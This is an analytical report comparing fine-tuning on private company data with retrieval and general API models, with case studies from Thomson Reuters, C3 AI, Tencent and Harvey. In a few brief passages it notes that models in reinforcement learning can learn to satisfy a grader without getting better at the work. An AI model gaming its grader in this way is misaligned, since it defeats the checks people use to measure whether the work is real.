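# Fine-tuning on private company data: the gains over general models, and whether specialist vendors or API providers will do the work

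## What is fine-tuning on private data, and what is the argument for specialist vendors?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further for a narrower purpose. Fine-tuning on private data uses company material that isn't on the public web, such as customer records, contracts, source code and internal notes. Companies do it hoping to get a model that handles their own work better than a general model they could rent.

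Companies could rent a general model, a large model that its maker sells for all purposes and that customers use as it comes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the API providers in this report, sell access to such models over the internet through an API, which lets a customer's software send in text and get text back. Specialist vendors build models or AI products for one industry, or train models to order for client companies. People disagree about whether specialist vendors, API providers or the companies themselves will do the work of turning company records into better models, and about whether that work is worth doing at all.

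### How developers make a general model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Developers adjust the parameters to maximise the sum, over all the text, of log P(next token | the tokens before it), the objective that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives for this stage. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pre-training.

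A pre-trained model is of little use to a customer because it only continues text. *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on model training (Verma, 2026), gives the example that such a model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, since quiz questions usually come in lists. Developers fix this with post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and graded attempts at tasks. Post-training changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge.

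Both stages end before any customer uses the model, and neither includes a company's internal files unless they had leaked onto the web.

### Ways to adapt a model to one company

An insurer might want a model that can read a new car or home claim and recommend what to check and what to pay. Its records of each past claim include a form, photographs, an adjuster's notes, letters, the policy wording in force at the time and the amount paid. Travelers, an American insurer, handled more than 1.5 million claims in one year, according to OpenAI (2026).

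The cheapest approach is prompting, in which staff write instructions and perhaps paste in a few old claims with the right decision attached. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, whom Cisco cites, compares instructions alone to having a task described, instructions with examples to being shown how to do it, and fine-tuning to practicing it.

Retrieval goes further by having software search the insurer's documents and put what it finds into the model's input, so the model receives a question about flood cover together with the flood clause. The insurer needs a searchable, up-to-date document store, as well as rules on who may see which documents. It can add to that store every day, whereas fine-tuning, as *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out, relies on a fixed snapshot of knowledge.

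A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. It lets the model query the claims database, open the policy, find that the dates disagree and search again. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on the model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal and tax work, describes a harness for research questions. A planner splits the question into steps, typically three to five. Separate workers research one step each, with a limit on tool calls. The planner then looks for gaps, and a final component with no tools writes the answer with citations. The authors chose this design partly because authoritative legal material is often in private or licensed databases that web search can't reach.

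Unlike prompting, retrieval and harnesses, training changes a model's parameters. To train a model, the insurer needs either an API provider that offers fine-tuning or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. *DP-SelFT* (2026) gives two reasons why firms often use an open-weight model even when it is weaker: providers tend not to offer fine-tuning for their newest models, and sending medical or customer records to an outside API may break the law or company rules. The model the insurer starts from is called its base model.

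**Continued pre-training** trains the model further on next-token prediction, using domain text, mainly to add knowledge. Our insurer would need a large volume of adjusters' notes, manuals and engineers' reports. For *Thomson*, Chen and colleagues selected 200 billion tokens from a public and proprietary collection of more than 19 trillion, after filtering, removing duplicates and rephrasing.

**Supervised examples** are pairs of an input and a good output, here a claim file and the assessment an experienced adjuster wrote for it. Training makes the model more likely to produce the adjuster's words when given the file. Companies can also generate pairs from internal documents. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this to train a model that answers staff questions without looking anything up. A known weakness of imitation is that a model can copy how a behavior looks without learning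 to carry it out. Verma trained a model on traces of people who searched, found the results thin and searched again. The model imitated the look of a search but ran only one, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

A variant of fine-tuning trains the model on people's preferences. For example, the model drafts two letters to a policyholder, an adjuster picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write letters like the one chosen.

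**Reinforcement learning** needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no example answers to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The insurer could hide the outcome of a closed claim, have the model work through the file, and score its answer by how close it came to the final settlement. The results depend heavily on the grader, since some settlements were mistakes and the model would learn to repeat them. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It is also unclear how much new ability the method creates. In Verma's experiments, which used small models and a handful of chips, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 tries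 fell by about three points.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to limit how much of the model changes, and a company can combine it with any of these training signals. The original parameters stay fixed and training adjusts only a small added set, which Ksolves' *The Hidden Arms Race in Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes as lightweight adapter layers. For example, instead of learning a new 4,096 × 4,096 grid of numbers, LoRA might learn two smaller grids, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, and add their product to the original. This reduces the numbers to train from 16.8 million to about 131,000, or less than 1%.

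Any of this training can cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple LoRA training, which improved the target tasks but made other capabilities worse. The usual precaution is to mix general material with the company's own, as the developers of *Wnuan* did.

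### What counts as private data

Documents are the most obvious kind of private data. Travelers used more than 3 million of them to train TravelersLLM, its own insurance model. Databases hold structured records such as payments, policy dates and repair costs, and their column names may make sense only to the people who chose them. Code can be private because the company wrote it or because little code in that language is public. *The Downside of Streamlined Fine-Tuning for Frontier Labs* discusses the bank Morgan Stanley, which fine-tuned open-weight models to write Q, a language common in high-performance finance and rare elsewhere.

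Expert judgement is harder to collect, because much of it was never written down. The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to sort financial documents the way its investors would. Bridgewater's *Learning to replicate expert judgment in financial tasks* says that an explicit prompt conveys only the intuition an expert can put into words. Labelled examples can convey more if the labels are right. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* reports that the project began with labels from outside contractors, many of which turned out to be wrong, and that the disputed cases then went to Bridgewater's own professionals. An insurer would face the same problem with its senior adjusters, who can often tell that a claim is odd before they can explain why.

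The newest kind of private data is logs of AI systems at work, which record what a user asked, which tools the model called, and whether the user kept the result. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* says this sort of usage data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of AI coding software, post-train competitive models without the resources of a large lab.

Most companies keep these kinds of data in separate systems. At the insurer, photographs are in one system and payments in another, a firm it bought ten years ago still has its own claim codes, and the legal department will not share its files. Fragmented data is private data spread over systems that differ in format, owner, permissions and quality.

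### The argument for specialist vendors

Several writers have made parts of the case. Put together, it runs:

1. Private data holds knowledge that general models lack.
2. Training on that data gives large gains over general models.
3. The gains last long enough to repay their cost.
4. The data is too fragmented for anyone to automate the training.
5. So the work goes to specialist vendors and not to API providers.

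Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, offers a good reason to believe that the knowledge is missing. For most kinds of work, Reed argues, public text contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of the steps people took. The web has plenty of articles on assessing water damage, but not ten years of files showing what each adjuster checked, what the insurer paid and which customers sued. Still, this may not hold for a given company, because a large part of any claims archive is ordinary English about burst pipes and dented doors, and another million such notes may teach a model very little. Salesforce built the enterprise model in *Salesforce Koa* (2026) from public and synthetic data only, so a win by a specialised model is not in itself evidence that private records are valuable.

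Even if the archive holds something new, training on it may add little when a general model can look up the same records. A fair comparison gives both models the same access, but companies do not always report one. Travelers (2026) announced that TravelersLLM consistently outperformed commercially available models on tens of thousands of insurance questions. The company did not name the models or the test, or say whether those models could search its documents.

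Large gains may also be short-lived, because both the base model and the insurer's repair prices go out of date. Lorica reports that C3 AI, a business software company, has repeated its training across five generations as better open-weight models appeared. Repeated fine-tuning can still be worthwhile if the months of benefit from each round justify its cost.

Software may be able to clean up messy company data, so the messiness alone doesn't settle the claim about automation. In July 2026, Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counted more than 25 startups working on reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. It described platforms that increasingly automate the cycle of finding a model's failures, building tests and training against them, but called knowing what data to use, and in what mix, "still closer to craft than process". If software comes to do that too, an API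 provider can sell it to every insurer at once, however valuable and durable the gains from fine-tuning are.

The conclusion about vendors does not follow even if all four premises are true, because companies can do the work themselves, as Travelers did with its own engineers and data scientists. Fragmentation may favour doing it in-house, since employees already know which databases are unreliable and whom to ask for the legal files, which an outside vendor would have to learn. Gradient Flow accepts much of the case for private data but reaches a different conclusion, that the big laboratories end up competing against their own customers.

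API providers can compete for this work too. *RL as a service will outcompete AGI companies*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that whoever builds a private dataset for a task and trains on it has the best model for that task, and that rivals must repeat the same trial and error. One reply there is that the laboratories can afford to buy the data, or the teams that make it, and train a general model on it that would do the task just as well and everything else better. Reed raises the possibility that the laboratories will enter industries one at a time and run the business themselves. The argument for specialised training therefore supports specialist vendors only if an outside specialist can do this work better or more cheaply than both the client's staff and the API provider.

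### The case for general models

Opponents of fine-tuning can agree that companies hold valuable private data and still argue against training on it. To settle an insurance claim, for example, a model needs the current file, the policy as it stood on the day of the accident and current repair prices. Retrieval and tools supply these when the model needs them. The adjuster can open the source and check it, and the insurer can control which employee sees which record, which is very hard once a model has been trained on the records. The insurer can also switch to a better general model when one comes out and keep its documents and tools, whereas it would have to train a fine-tuned model again to keep up.

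If general models can read private data on demand, training on it may add little, and if they improve quickly, any gain may not last. OpenAI recommended fine-tuning as the "tailored option" in 2025. In May 2026 it began withdrawing its self-serve service, saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 (itself since superseded) had left fewer uses for it, as Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good tools and careful context. *Rethinking RL as a service* reaches a similar conclusion about the value for money most companies would get.

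Travelers is an example on this side of the argument too. It connected OpenAI's models to its claims systems to build a voice assistant that takes customers' first reports of car damage. OpenAI reports that 85–90% of the customers who use it now complete their filing that way. This is a vendor's figure that counts only completed filings, and taking a report is much easier than deciding what to pay. Still, the assistant shows that a general model can do useful work inside an insurer just by being given access to its systems.

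The best reply is that access to a company's data doesn't give a model everything it needs. O'Neill and Jayasekara (2025), in *Amnesiac generalist behemoths are not the future of language models*, compare a general model to a brilliant intern who does a task perfectly on Monday and needs the whole explanation again soon after. Both work for Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running models, so they have a stake in the answer. Written notes and stored memory solve part of this problem, since a harness can include the earlier explanation each time the model is used. They help less with the kind of judgement Bridgewater wanted, which its experts could exercise but not write down. A general model can read past decisions as examples, perhaps a few dozen similar claims at a time, while training can use a hundred thousand. Much of the disagreement is about how much the model would learn from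 the additional claims.

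## What does training add beyond giving a model access to the data?

To measure what training contributes, an insurer has to give a general model the same records as its trained model, through search and tools, and then compare the two. The difference is the training gain:

training gain = score of the trained system − score of the best untrained system with the same access to the data

The gain from training can look larger than it is if the general model used for comparison has a poor search system or lacks access to the same data. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters model scored 0.83 on factuality, the proportion of a model's assertions whose citations hold up when checked, while leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's legal databases, and the other models searched the open web.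 Some of the difference probably comes from Westlaw being a better source to cite, and the scores can't show how much.

A trained model can also use search. Most companies will want a search system anyway, so the practical question is what training adds to it.

### C3 AI's Narwhal

C3 AI, a business software company, has its own closed-source programming language for data models and business logic, so general models have had little chance to learn it. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes Narwhal, the company's 27-billion-parameter model. C3 AI made it by continuing to pre-train an open-weight model on the company's own code, then training it further with reinforcement learning.

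C3 AI tested Narwhal on 97 tasks from real work. In each task, the model fills in an empty function from a description, and its code must pass unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output). C3 AI compared Narwhal with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have both since been superseded. Those two models passed 11% of the tasks with a single search of C3 AI's documentation, taking one or two seconds per task. With tools and written guidance on the platform, they passed about 60% but took about two minutes per task. Narwhal passed 74%, taking under a second per task.

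Training adds 63 points over plain retrieval and 14 over an untrained model with tools. By the definition above, the gain is 14 points, because the tools were already available. But code autocompletion can't take two minutes, and plain retrieval, which passed 11%, was the best untrained system C3 AI tested that was fast enough. So 63 points is a reasonable figure for autocompletion, and 14 for work where the programmer can wait.

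Training probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain, because the 95% interval around the 14-point difference runs from roughly 1 point to 27. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.5 points for Narwhal and 5.0 for the general models with tools. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(4.5² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so the true error is smaller if they tended to fail on the same ones. Checking this would require task-by-task results, but C3 AI published only totals.

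There are other reasons for caution. C3 AI wrote the test and sells AI systems to companies. It tested the eleventh version of Narwhal, and if the developers chose among versions by their scores on these 97 tasks, the winning score is somewhat inflated. The developers don't report whether they removed the 97 functions from the code they trained on. They also give no score for Narwhal's base model with the same tools, so the 14 points reflect both the effect of training and the differences between that model and two much larger ones. As a result, the test could easily understate what training did.

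C3 AI reports a separate result for reinforcement learning. The developers collected questions that Narwhal had answered badly in real use, wrote a rubric for good answers, and had another language model grade Narwhal's attempts. Narwhal's score on questions it had not trained on rose from 65% to 83%. This 18-point rise is over an earlier version of Narwhal, so it isn't a training gain in the sense used here. A model can also learn to satisfy a grader without getting better at the work. But Narwhal's pass rate on the coding tasks, which are graded by unit tests rather than a language model, rose by 6–8 points after the same training, so at least some of the improvement was real.

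### Training and retrieval on the same files

The cleanest comparison comes from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same 120,000 internal C++ files in two ways, as training text and as a collection to search. They showed six open-weight models 20 lines of code from other files and asked for the next line, 50,000 times. An answer counted only if it matched the real line exactly.

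The researchers tried several search methods. BM25 ranks snippets by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The others use neural networks to compare snippets by meaning. These are the average scores, with the difference that fine-tuning made for each method:

| Search method | Untrained models | Fine-tuned models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.79% | 44.20% | 19.41 |
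| UniXcoder (neural) | 41.64% | 52.08% | 10.44 |
| CodeT5 (neural) | 42.34% | 52.11% | 9.77 |
| CoCoSoDa (neural) | 49.17% | 56.45% | 7.28 |
| BM25 (keyword) | 53.76% | 57.43% | 3.67 |

Training adds less when the search is better. A company that had tried only UniXcoder for search would have attributed a 10-point gain to training, although a simple keyword search would have achieved most of that gain without training. Fine-tuning without search scored almost 10 points lower than search without fine-tuning. Combining the two still beat either method alone in every comparison.

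Retrieval also improved more than fine-tuning when more files were added. When Wang and colleagues went from 90,000 files to 120,000, keyword search gained another 2.26 points on the three smallest Qwen models, while fine-tuning gained 0.35. But retrieval needs more computation each time someone uses it. Adding five snippets lengthened the average input from about 250 tokens to 2,500 and cut processing speed from 4,031 tokens a second to 874. Fine-tuning took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight A100 chips, depending on the model, and added no running time afterwards.

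Two differences may explain why retrieval more than doubled the score at Tencent but had no measurable effect at C3 AI. The first is the task, since finishing a line is much easier than writing a function in an unfamiliar language. The second is the material searched. Tencent searched more than 900,000 pieces of code, many of which presumably resemble what a programmer is writing, while C3 AI searched its documentation. C3 AI's 11% may be partly a result of searching documentation when code examples would have helped more.

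Training does better on documents, at least in small collections. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested a method called EntiGraph, in which a language model rewrites a few source documents into a much larger body of text for continued pre-training. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, from 39.5% to 56.2% on questions about the documents, without access to them during the test. That gain is more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, which implies that accuracy with retrieval was 60% or a little less. Retrieval was easy in this test because the searches almost always found the right passage. As at Tencent, training and retrieval together did better than retrieval alone.

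*Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) found that LoRA adapters trained on collections of 1 to 99 documents answered questions from memory better than a model with keyword search did. The paper limits this claim to its own task and hardware and adds a caution about the metric. Cleaning up the training examples raised the score on a 15-document collection by 28 points, more than any change to the model's design did, so a failed attempt at training may be due more to the examples than to the method.

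A vendor who wants to show a gain from training has little excuse for leaving out a comparison with retrieval, because the retrieval system can be simple. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) compared two multi-stage systems with a simple one that finds relevant passages and puts them into the model's input in their original order. The simple system matched or beat the more complicated ones on several tests of answering questions about long documents.

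These experiments don't establish what training adds to the strongest models. The models in the Tencent test had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and got one search per question. A current general model can search again when the first results are incomplete, as the models with tools did at C3 AI. Based on the pattern in the table, I think training would add even less to such a model on tasks where looking things up is enough.

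### Why training can help where retrieval fails

Some tasks require more than looking things up. A function in C3 AI's language has to follow many conventions, such as those for naming, data types and fetching records, and the manual page for one doesn't help with the others. Suppose a function depends on 20 conventions and a model gets each right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it writes a fully correct function only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 98.5% per convention, it succeeds 74% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in accuracy can make a useless model useful. Delgoshaie and colleagues describe this problem in general models, which found relevant documentation but still couldn't write working code.

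Retrieval can also miss part of the evidence. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which proposes an alternative to retrieval, lists the usual causes. The software cuts documents into chunks, which can separate a rule from its exception. It returns a fixed number of chunks, which may not cover the question. Space in the model's input is also limited, and models sometimes overlook or misread what is there. Retrieval may still be enough for an insurer's question about one flood claim, but probably not for "which of our flood claims were decided by the wording of the exclusion?"

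Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built a test around questions of this kind with Engram, a startup that trains models on organisations' records. The test, described in *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026), uses the archive of an invented law firm called Calderwood & Harkness. The archive has 266 client matters (individual pieces of legal work), 9,288 files and 108 million tokens, far too many for a model to read for each question. The 250 tasks involve finding things like precedents or a client's usual preferences, often with no obvious keyword to search for.

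GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, met about half of the grading criteria and took five minutes or more per task. They mostly reasoned correctly about the files they found, but they stopped searching too early. On tasks that required a long list of matters or facts, neither model ever produced a complete answer. Pereyra and Grupen think the models had no overview of the archive's contents and so couldn't judge when they had searched enough.

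Engram's remedy was to have a model study the archive before anyone asked a question. It took Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, and let it explore the files and condense them into 1 million tokens of structured notes. Engram then trained the model on questions and answers it had generated itself, so that it also held some of the archive in its parameters. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* gives the results:

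- The share of grading criteria met rose by more than 15%, and the share of tasks completed by nearly 10%. Harvey's wording leaves open whether these are percentage points.
- The model used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed.
- Cost per query fell by 90%, with results that Harvey calls competitive with leading general models.
- For every 100,000 tokens, the trained model earned 190.8 grading points, the best general model 129.3, and untrained models of similar size 37.2.

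It is hard to say how much of this came from training. A 27-billion-parameter model costs less per token than a large general model regardless of its training, which probably explains much of the cost saving. The notes may explain much of the quality, and a general model could read them too. The trained model should therefore be compared with Opus 4.8, or a newer model, given the same notes. Pereyra and Grupen themselves suggest improving search with indexes, summaries and memory, none of which requires changing a model's parameters. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the site of the investor Sequoia Capital, Engram's founders argue that storing everything and rereading it is expensive and confuses models. That is a good objection to using raw files, but a weaker one to using a short set of notes.

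The invented archive also makes studying look easier than it would be at a real firm. Its makers wrote a specification of about 1,000 tokens for each matter, then used it to generate the files and work out the correct answers. The facts behind the tasks therefore total about 270,000 tokens, spread over 108 million tokens of generated documents, and one million tokens of notes could in principle hold them all. A real archive contains more that nobody could reconstruct from a page of facts, and lawyers add to it every day. The saving on each query also has to cover the cost of studying, which AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes as a preparation cost spread over later queries.

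Harvey reports a better-controlled comparison on a different task, reviewing the documents of a company that is up for sale. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, met 46.1% of the criteria in a harness that let it delegate parts of the reading to copies of itself, and 60.1% after training in that same harness. The data, tools and starting model stayed the same, so the 14-point gain came from training. Most of it came from correcting the model's tendency to delegate too little of the reading. The result supports training models for legal work, but because Harvey used no customer data, it isn't evidence that law firms' private records are valuable for that training.

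### Where retrieval is better

Lorica recommends retrieval for information that changes, such as repair prices, or that is too large to put into a model's parameters. A fine-tuned model would need more training for each new price, and the insurer would have to check that the old one was gone.

Deleting information from a trained model is harder still. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her records, staff can remove the files from a document store and search will stop finding them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a particular fact is hard to locate in a model's parameters, and that methods for making models unlearn facts are immature. It gives these problems as a reason most working AI agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect.

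Permissions are hard to enforce in a trained model because it has one set of parameters for everyone. A lawyer might get an answer that draws on another client's confidential matter, and neither she nor her firm would necessarily notice. A firm could train a separate LoRA adapter for each group of people who may see the same files. That might work for five groups, but it won't work for a large law firm where every matter has its own access list.

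*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) observes that when retrieval finds the wrong passage, the model quotes it faithfully. But the reader can open the source and see the mistake, which isn't possible when the answer comes from the model's parameters.

### Forgetting

Training can also weaken what the model could already do, and a company that tests only its own task won't notice. A model's abilities share parameters, so training it to predict C++ files also changes parameters it uses for other tasks. In the Tencent experiment, the average score on HumanEval, a public test of writing short programs, fell from 44.7% to 34.0% after fine-tuning, and one of the Qwen models lost more than half its score. Scores on tests of reasoning about existing code fell by only about two points, and scores on translation between programming languages hardly changed.

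Kardos-Nyheim cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan which found that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to follow instructions more than it weakens its knowledge. This would be a serious problem for a law firm, whose requests usually specify a format, a jurisdiction and a client's preferences.

Thomson Reuters ran into forgetting in its early trials with LoRA, its technology chief, Joel Hron, told Lorica in an interview for The Data Exchange, *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). LoRA didn't prevent it, because the added parameters change the model's output on every task, including those unrelated to law. LoRA also has limited capacity for new material. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that it matches full training on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed that capacity.

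Chen and colleagues at the company later tested gentler forms of continued pre-training systematically, using LoRA, smaller training steps or shorter training. Each reduced forgetting but weakened the gain in law by about as much. After the later stages of training, none of these models was better in law or general ability than one that had skipped continued pre-training.

Merging worked better. The researchers trained the model hard on the new material and then averaged its parameters with those of the model they had started from:

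merged parameters = (1 − a) × old parameters + a × new parameters

The best results came from strong training followed by a small value of *a*, which keeps most of the old model. The resulting model beat the one without continued pre-training in both law and general ability after both received the same later training. Chen and colleagues say their approach almost completely eliminates forgetting, but the finished Thomson scored lower than the open-weight model they began with in coding (39.9, down from 43.9) and on a safety measure called robustness (60.3, down from 66.7). Its average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5.

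Training can also make a model stop searching, which defeats the plan of combining training with retrieval. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, includes OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a fine-tuned version of an open-weight Nemotron model. The Nemotron model made 2.9 searches on average and had a citation score of 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. The legal version made no searches and scored 0.005. Training doesn't always reduce searching, though. SEA-LION v4.8, which started from a closely related Nemotron model, searched more than its base model did (4.7 times against 2.9) and cited the law more accurately.

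Fabrication is a related risk. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on question-and-answer pairs, some with facts it could already recall and some with new ones. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. The researchers suggested that such training teaches a model to produce answers its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping before the model had learned most of the new facts avoided much of the damage.

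That experiment used an older model and short question-and-answer pairs, so it doesn't show that all training on private facts leads to fabrication. EntiGraph's longer texts, which present each fact in many forms, raised accuracy on the documents they covered. The experiment is still a good reason for an insurer to be careful about training on a list of policy numbers and payments. Training on how its adjusters assess claims is more promising, and the payments can stay in the database.

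## How large have the gains been in law?

Training has made legal AI models clearly better than the open-weight models they started from, and about as good as the best general models of the time. Most of the evidence comes from Thomson Reuters, which trained its Thomson model partly on its legal databases, and Harvey, which has no such archive and trained several open-weight models on legal tasks. Both published scores for the models they started from, which C3 AI did not do for Narwhal. But both sell legal AI and ran most of the tests themselves, and newer versions have since replaced all the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models they compared against.

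### Grading in the Legal Agent Benchmark

Both companies tested their models on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey wrote and published. LAB has more than 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, according to *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) by Applied Compute, a startup that trained two of Harvey's models.

Each task starts with a request of about 50 words, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer. The model gets a folder of documents about the client's matter, with the important facts scattered across several files. It uses tools to search and read the files, then saves a finished document such as a memo. A second language model marks whether the document meets each of about 50 criteria, which cover facts, conclusions, citations, recommendations and formatting.

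The rubric pass rate is the share of criteria the model met, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it met every criterion. If a model met each criterion 91% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass fewer than 1% of 50-criterion tasks (0.91⁵⁰). One of Harvey's trained models meets 91% of criteria and passes 13% of tasks, so its misses must cluster in certain tasks. Neither score is an ideal measure of usefulness. A memo can meet nearly all the criteria but omit a crucial clause, and a law firm can't rely on it. The all-pass rate counts a task as failed even when the only miss is a formatting error that a lawyer can quickly fix.

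Grading errors also matter more for the all-pass rate. Applied Compute treated verdicts as correct when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on them, and found that a cheaper grader, GPT-5 Mini, matched more than 97% of these verdicts. Even a 2% error rate means one wrong verdict in a typical task, which is enough to fail a perfect memo. Comparing all-pass rates from different graders is therefore risky.

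### How Thomson Reuters trained Thomson

Thomson started as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that had already been through post-training. Chen and colleagues then changed it in four stages.

In the first stage, the researchers tried to make Qwen's answers on contested political topics more balanced, not to improve its legal work. They found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished sensitive questions from neutral ones, removed it from the parameters, and trained the model on examples of balanced answers. The resulting model, Snowdon, was more neutral than Qwen but worse at long legal tasks, scoring 56.3% on LAB compared with Qwen's 70.6%.

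The next step was the continued pre-training and merging described earlier. About a third of the training text came from the company's archive, a third was rewritten versions of those documents, and a third was general material to limit forgetting.

The third stage used pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [h(better) − h(worse)]) + α × imitation loss

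Here h(answer) is the average, over the answer's tokens, of log(new probability ÷ old probability), β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The second term trains the model to copy the better answer directly. The researchers set α high for tasks with one correct answer and low or at zero for matters such as style. They skipped a separate stage of ordinary supervised training because it had caused rapid forgetting.

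The last stage was reinforcement learning, which compared each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Graders scored the answers against rubrics refined by legal experts, and other checks covered citations. As the researchers trained a smaller version of Thomson, the share of its claims supported by the sources it cited rose from 47% to 65%. In the final round, the model carried out complete research projects with the company's own search tools.

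### Thomson's scores

Chen and colleagues ran every model with the same prompts and, where a test involved tools, the same tools. These are the legal scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Gain | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (short reasoning tasks) | 78.8 | 82.3 | 3.5 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Information retrieval | 49.0 | 53.6 | 4.6 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 6.7 | 75.2 | 73.1 |
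| Classification | 68.7 | 70.9 | 2.2 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Questions about supplied documents | 74.1 | 79.7 | 5.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Summarisation | 82.5 | 90.0 | 7.5 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.0 | 2.6 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Lawyers' everyday queries | 86.7 | 89.2 | 2.5 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| Research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 1.6 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| LAB | 70.6 | 85.7 | 15.1 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
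| Average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 5.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 |

Thomson improved on Qwen in all ten categories. Its largest gain was on LAB, where Qwen was 16 points behind Opus 4.8, further than on any other test. The final round of reinforcement learning also included similar tasks, in which the model reads a set of files and produces a document. The LAB scores are evidently rubric pass rates, since no model completes close to 86% of the tasks.

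LAB has a large effect on the ranking too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5% on it, which pulled its legal average down to 75.6. Without LAB, the averages are 77.8 for Gemini, 77.6 for Thomson and 77.4 for both Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. These gaps are too small to show that any of the four is better at law than the others.

The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the most awkward for Thomson Reuters. This open-weight model came out in June 2026, two months before Thomson, and does about as well in law without any training on the company's archive. Switching from Qwen to GLM-5.2 would have improved the company's results in law about as much as the project did. Thomson Reuters could train GLM-5.2 too. It changed its starting model close to half a dozen times during the project, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. But a stronger starting model has less room to improve, so a gain of another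 five points is far from certain.

On seven openly described legal tests that the researchers list separately, Thomson's average rose from 63.2 to 69.6, while Opus 4.8 averaged 72.5. Opus did much better on exam questions, including those in LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions, where it scored 93.9 and Thomson scored 82.9. Qwen had scored 83.5 on LEXam before training, so training didn't help there.

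Some of the losses matter for legal work. Thomson's factuality score, which comes from general tests rather than legal ones, fell from 76.2 to 73.7. Its ability to recall facts and spot contradictions between documents barely changed, so the loss must come from the remaining part of the test, in which the supplied documents don't contain the answer and the model should say so.

The fall in robustness mentioned earlier may be worse than it looks, because the score combines two tests. One measures whether the model identifies when a legal question lacks necessary facts, and Thomson's score on it rose from 52.7 to 57.9. The other measures whether the model avoids relying on an overruled precedent even when a user tells it to rely on one. If robustness is the plain average of the two, Thomson's score on overruled precedents fell from about 81 to 63, while Opus 4.8 scored about 99. A law firm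 would want to look into this before letting the model draft arguments.

The rise in Thomson's overall average is a poor measure of its legal ability. More than a third of the rise comes from one test of political neutrality, on which Thomson scored 97.3 and Qwen 51.5.

A company can also improve a model without training it further, by using more computation for each question. Chen and colleagues had Qwen write three answers and then combine them into a final one. This raised Qwen's average score across four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2, nearly matching Thomson's 71.9 with a single answer. Thomson reached 73.9 with the same procedure, so its lead over Qwen shrank from 6.8 points to 2.7. But combining answers costs about four times as much per question, whereas training adds no cost per question once it is done.

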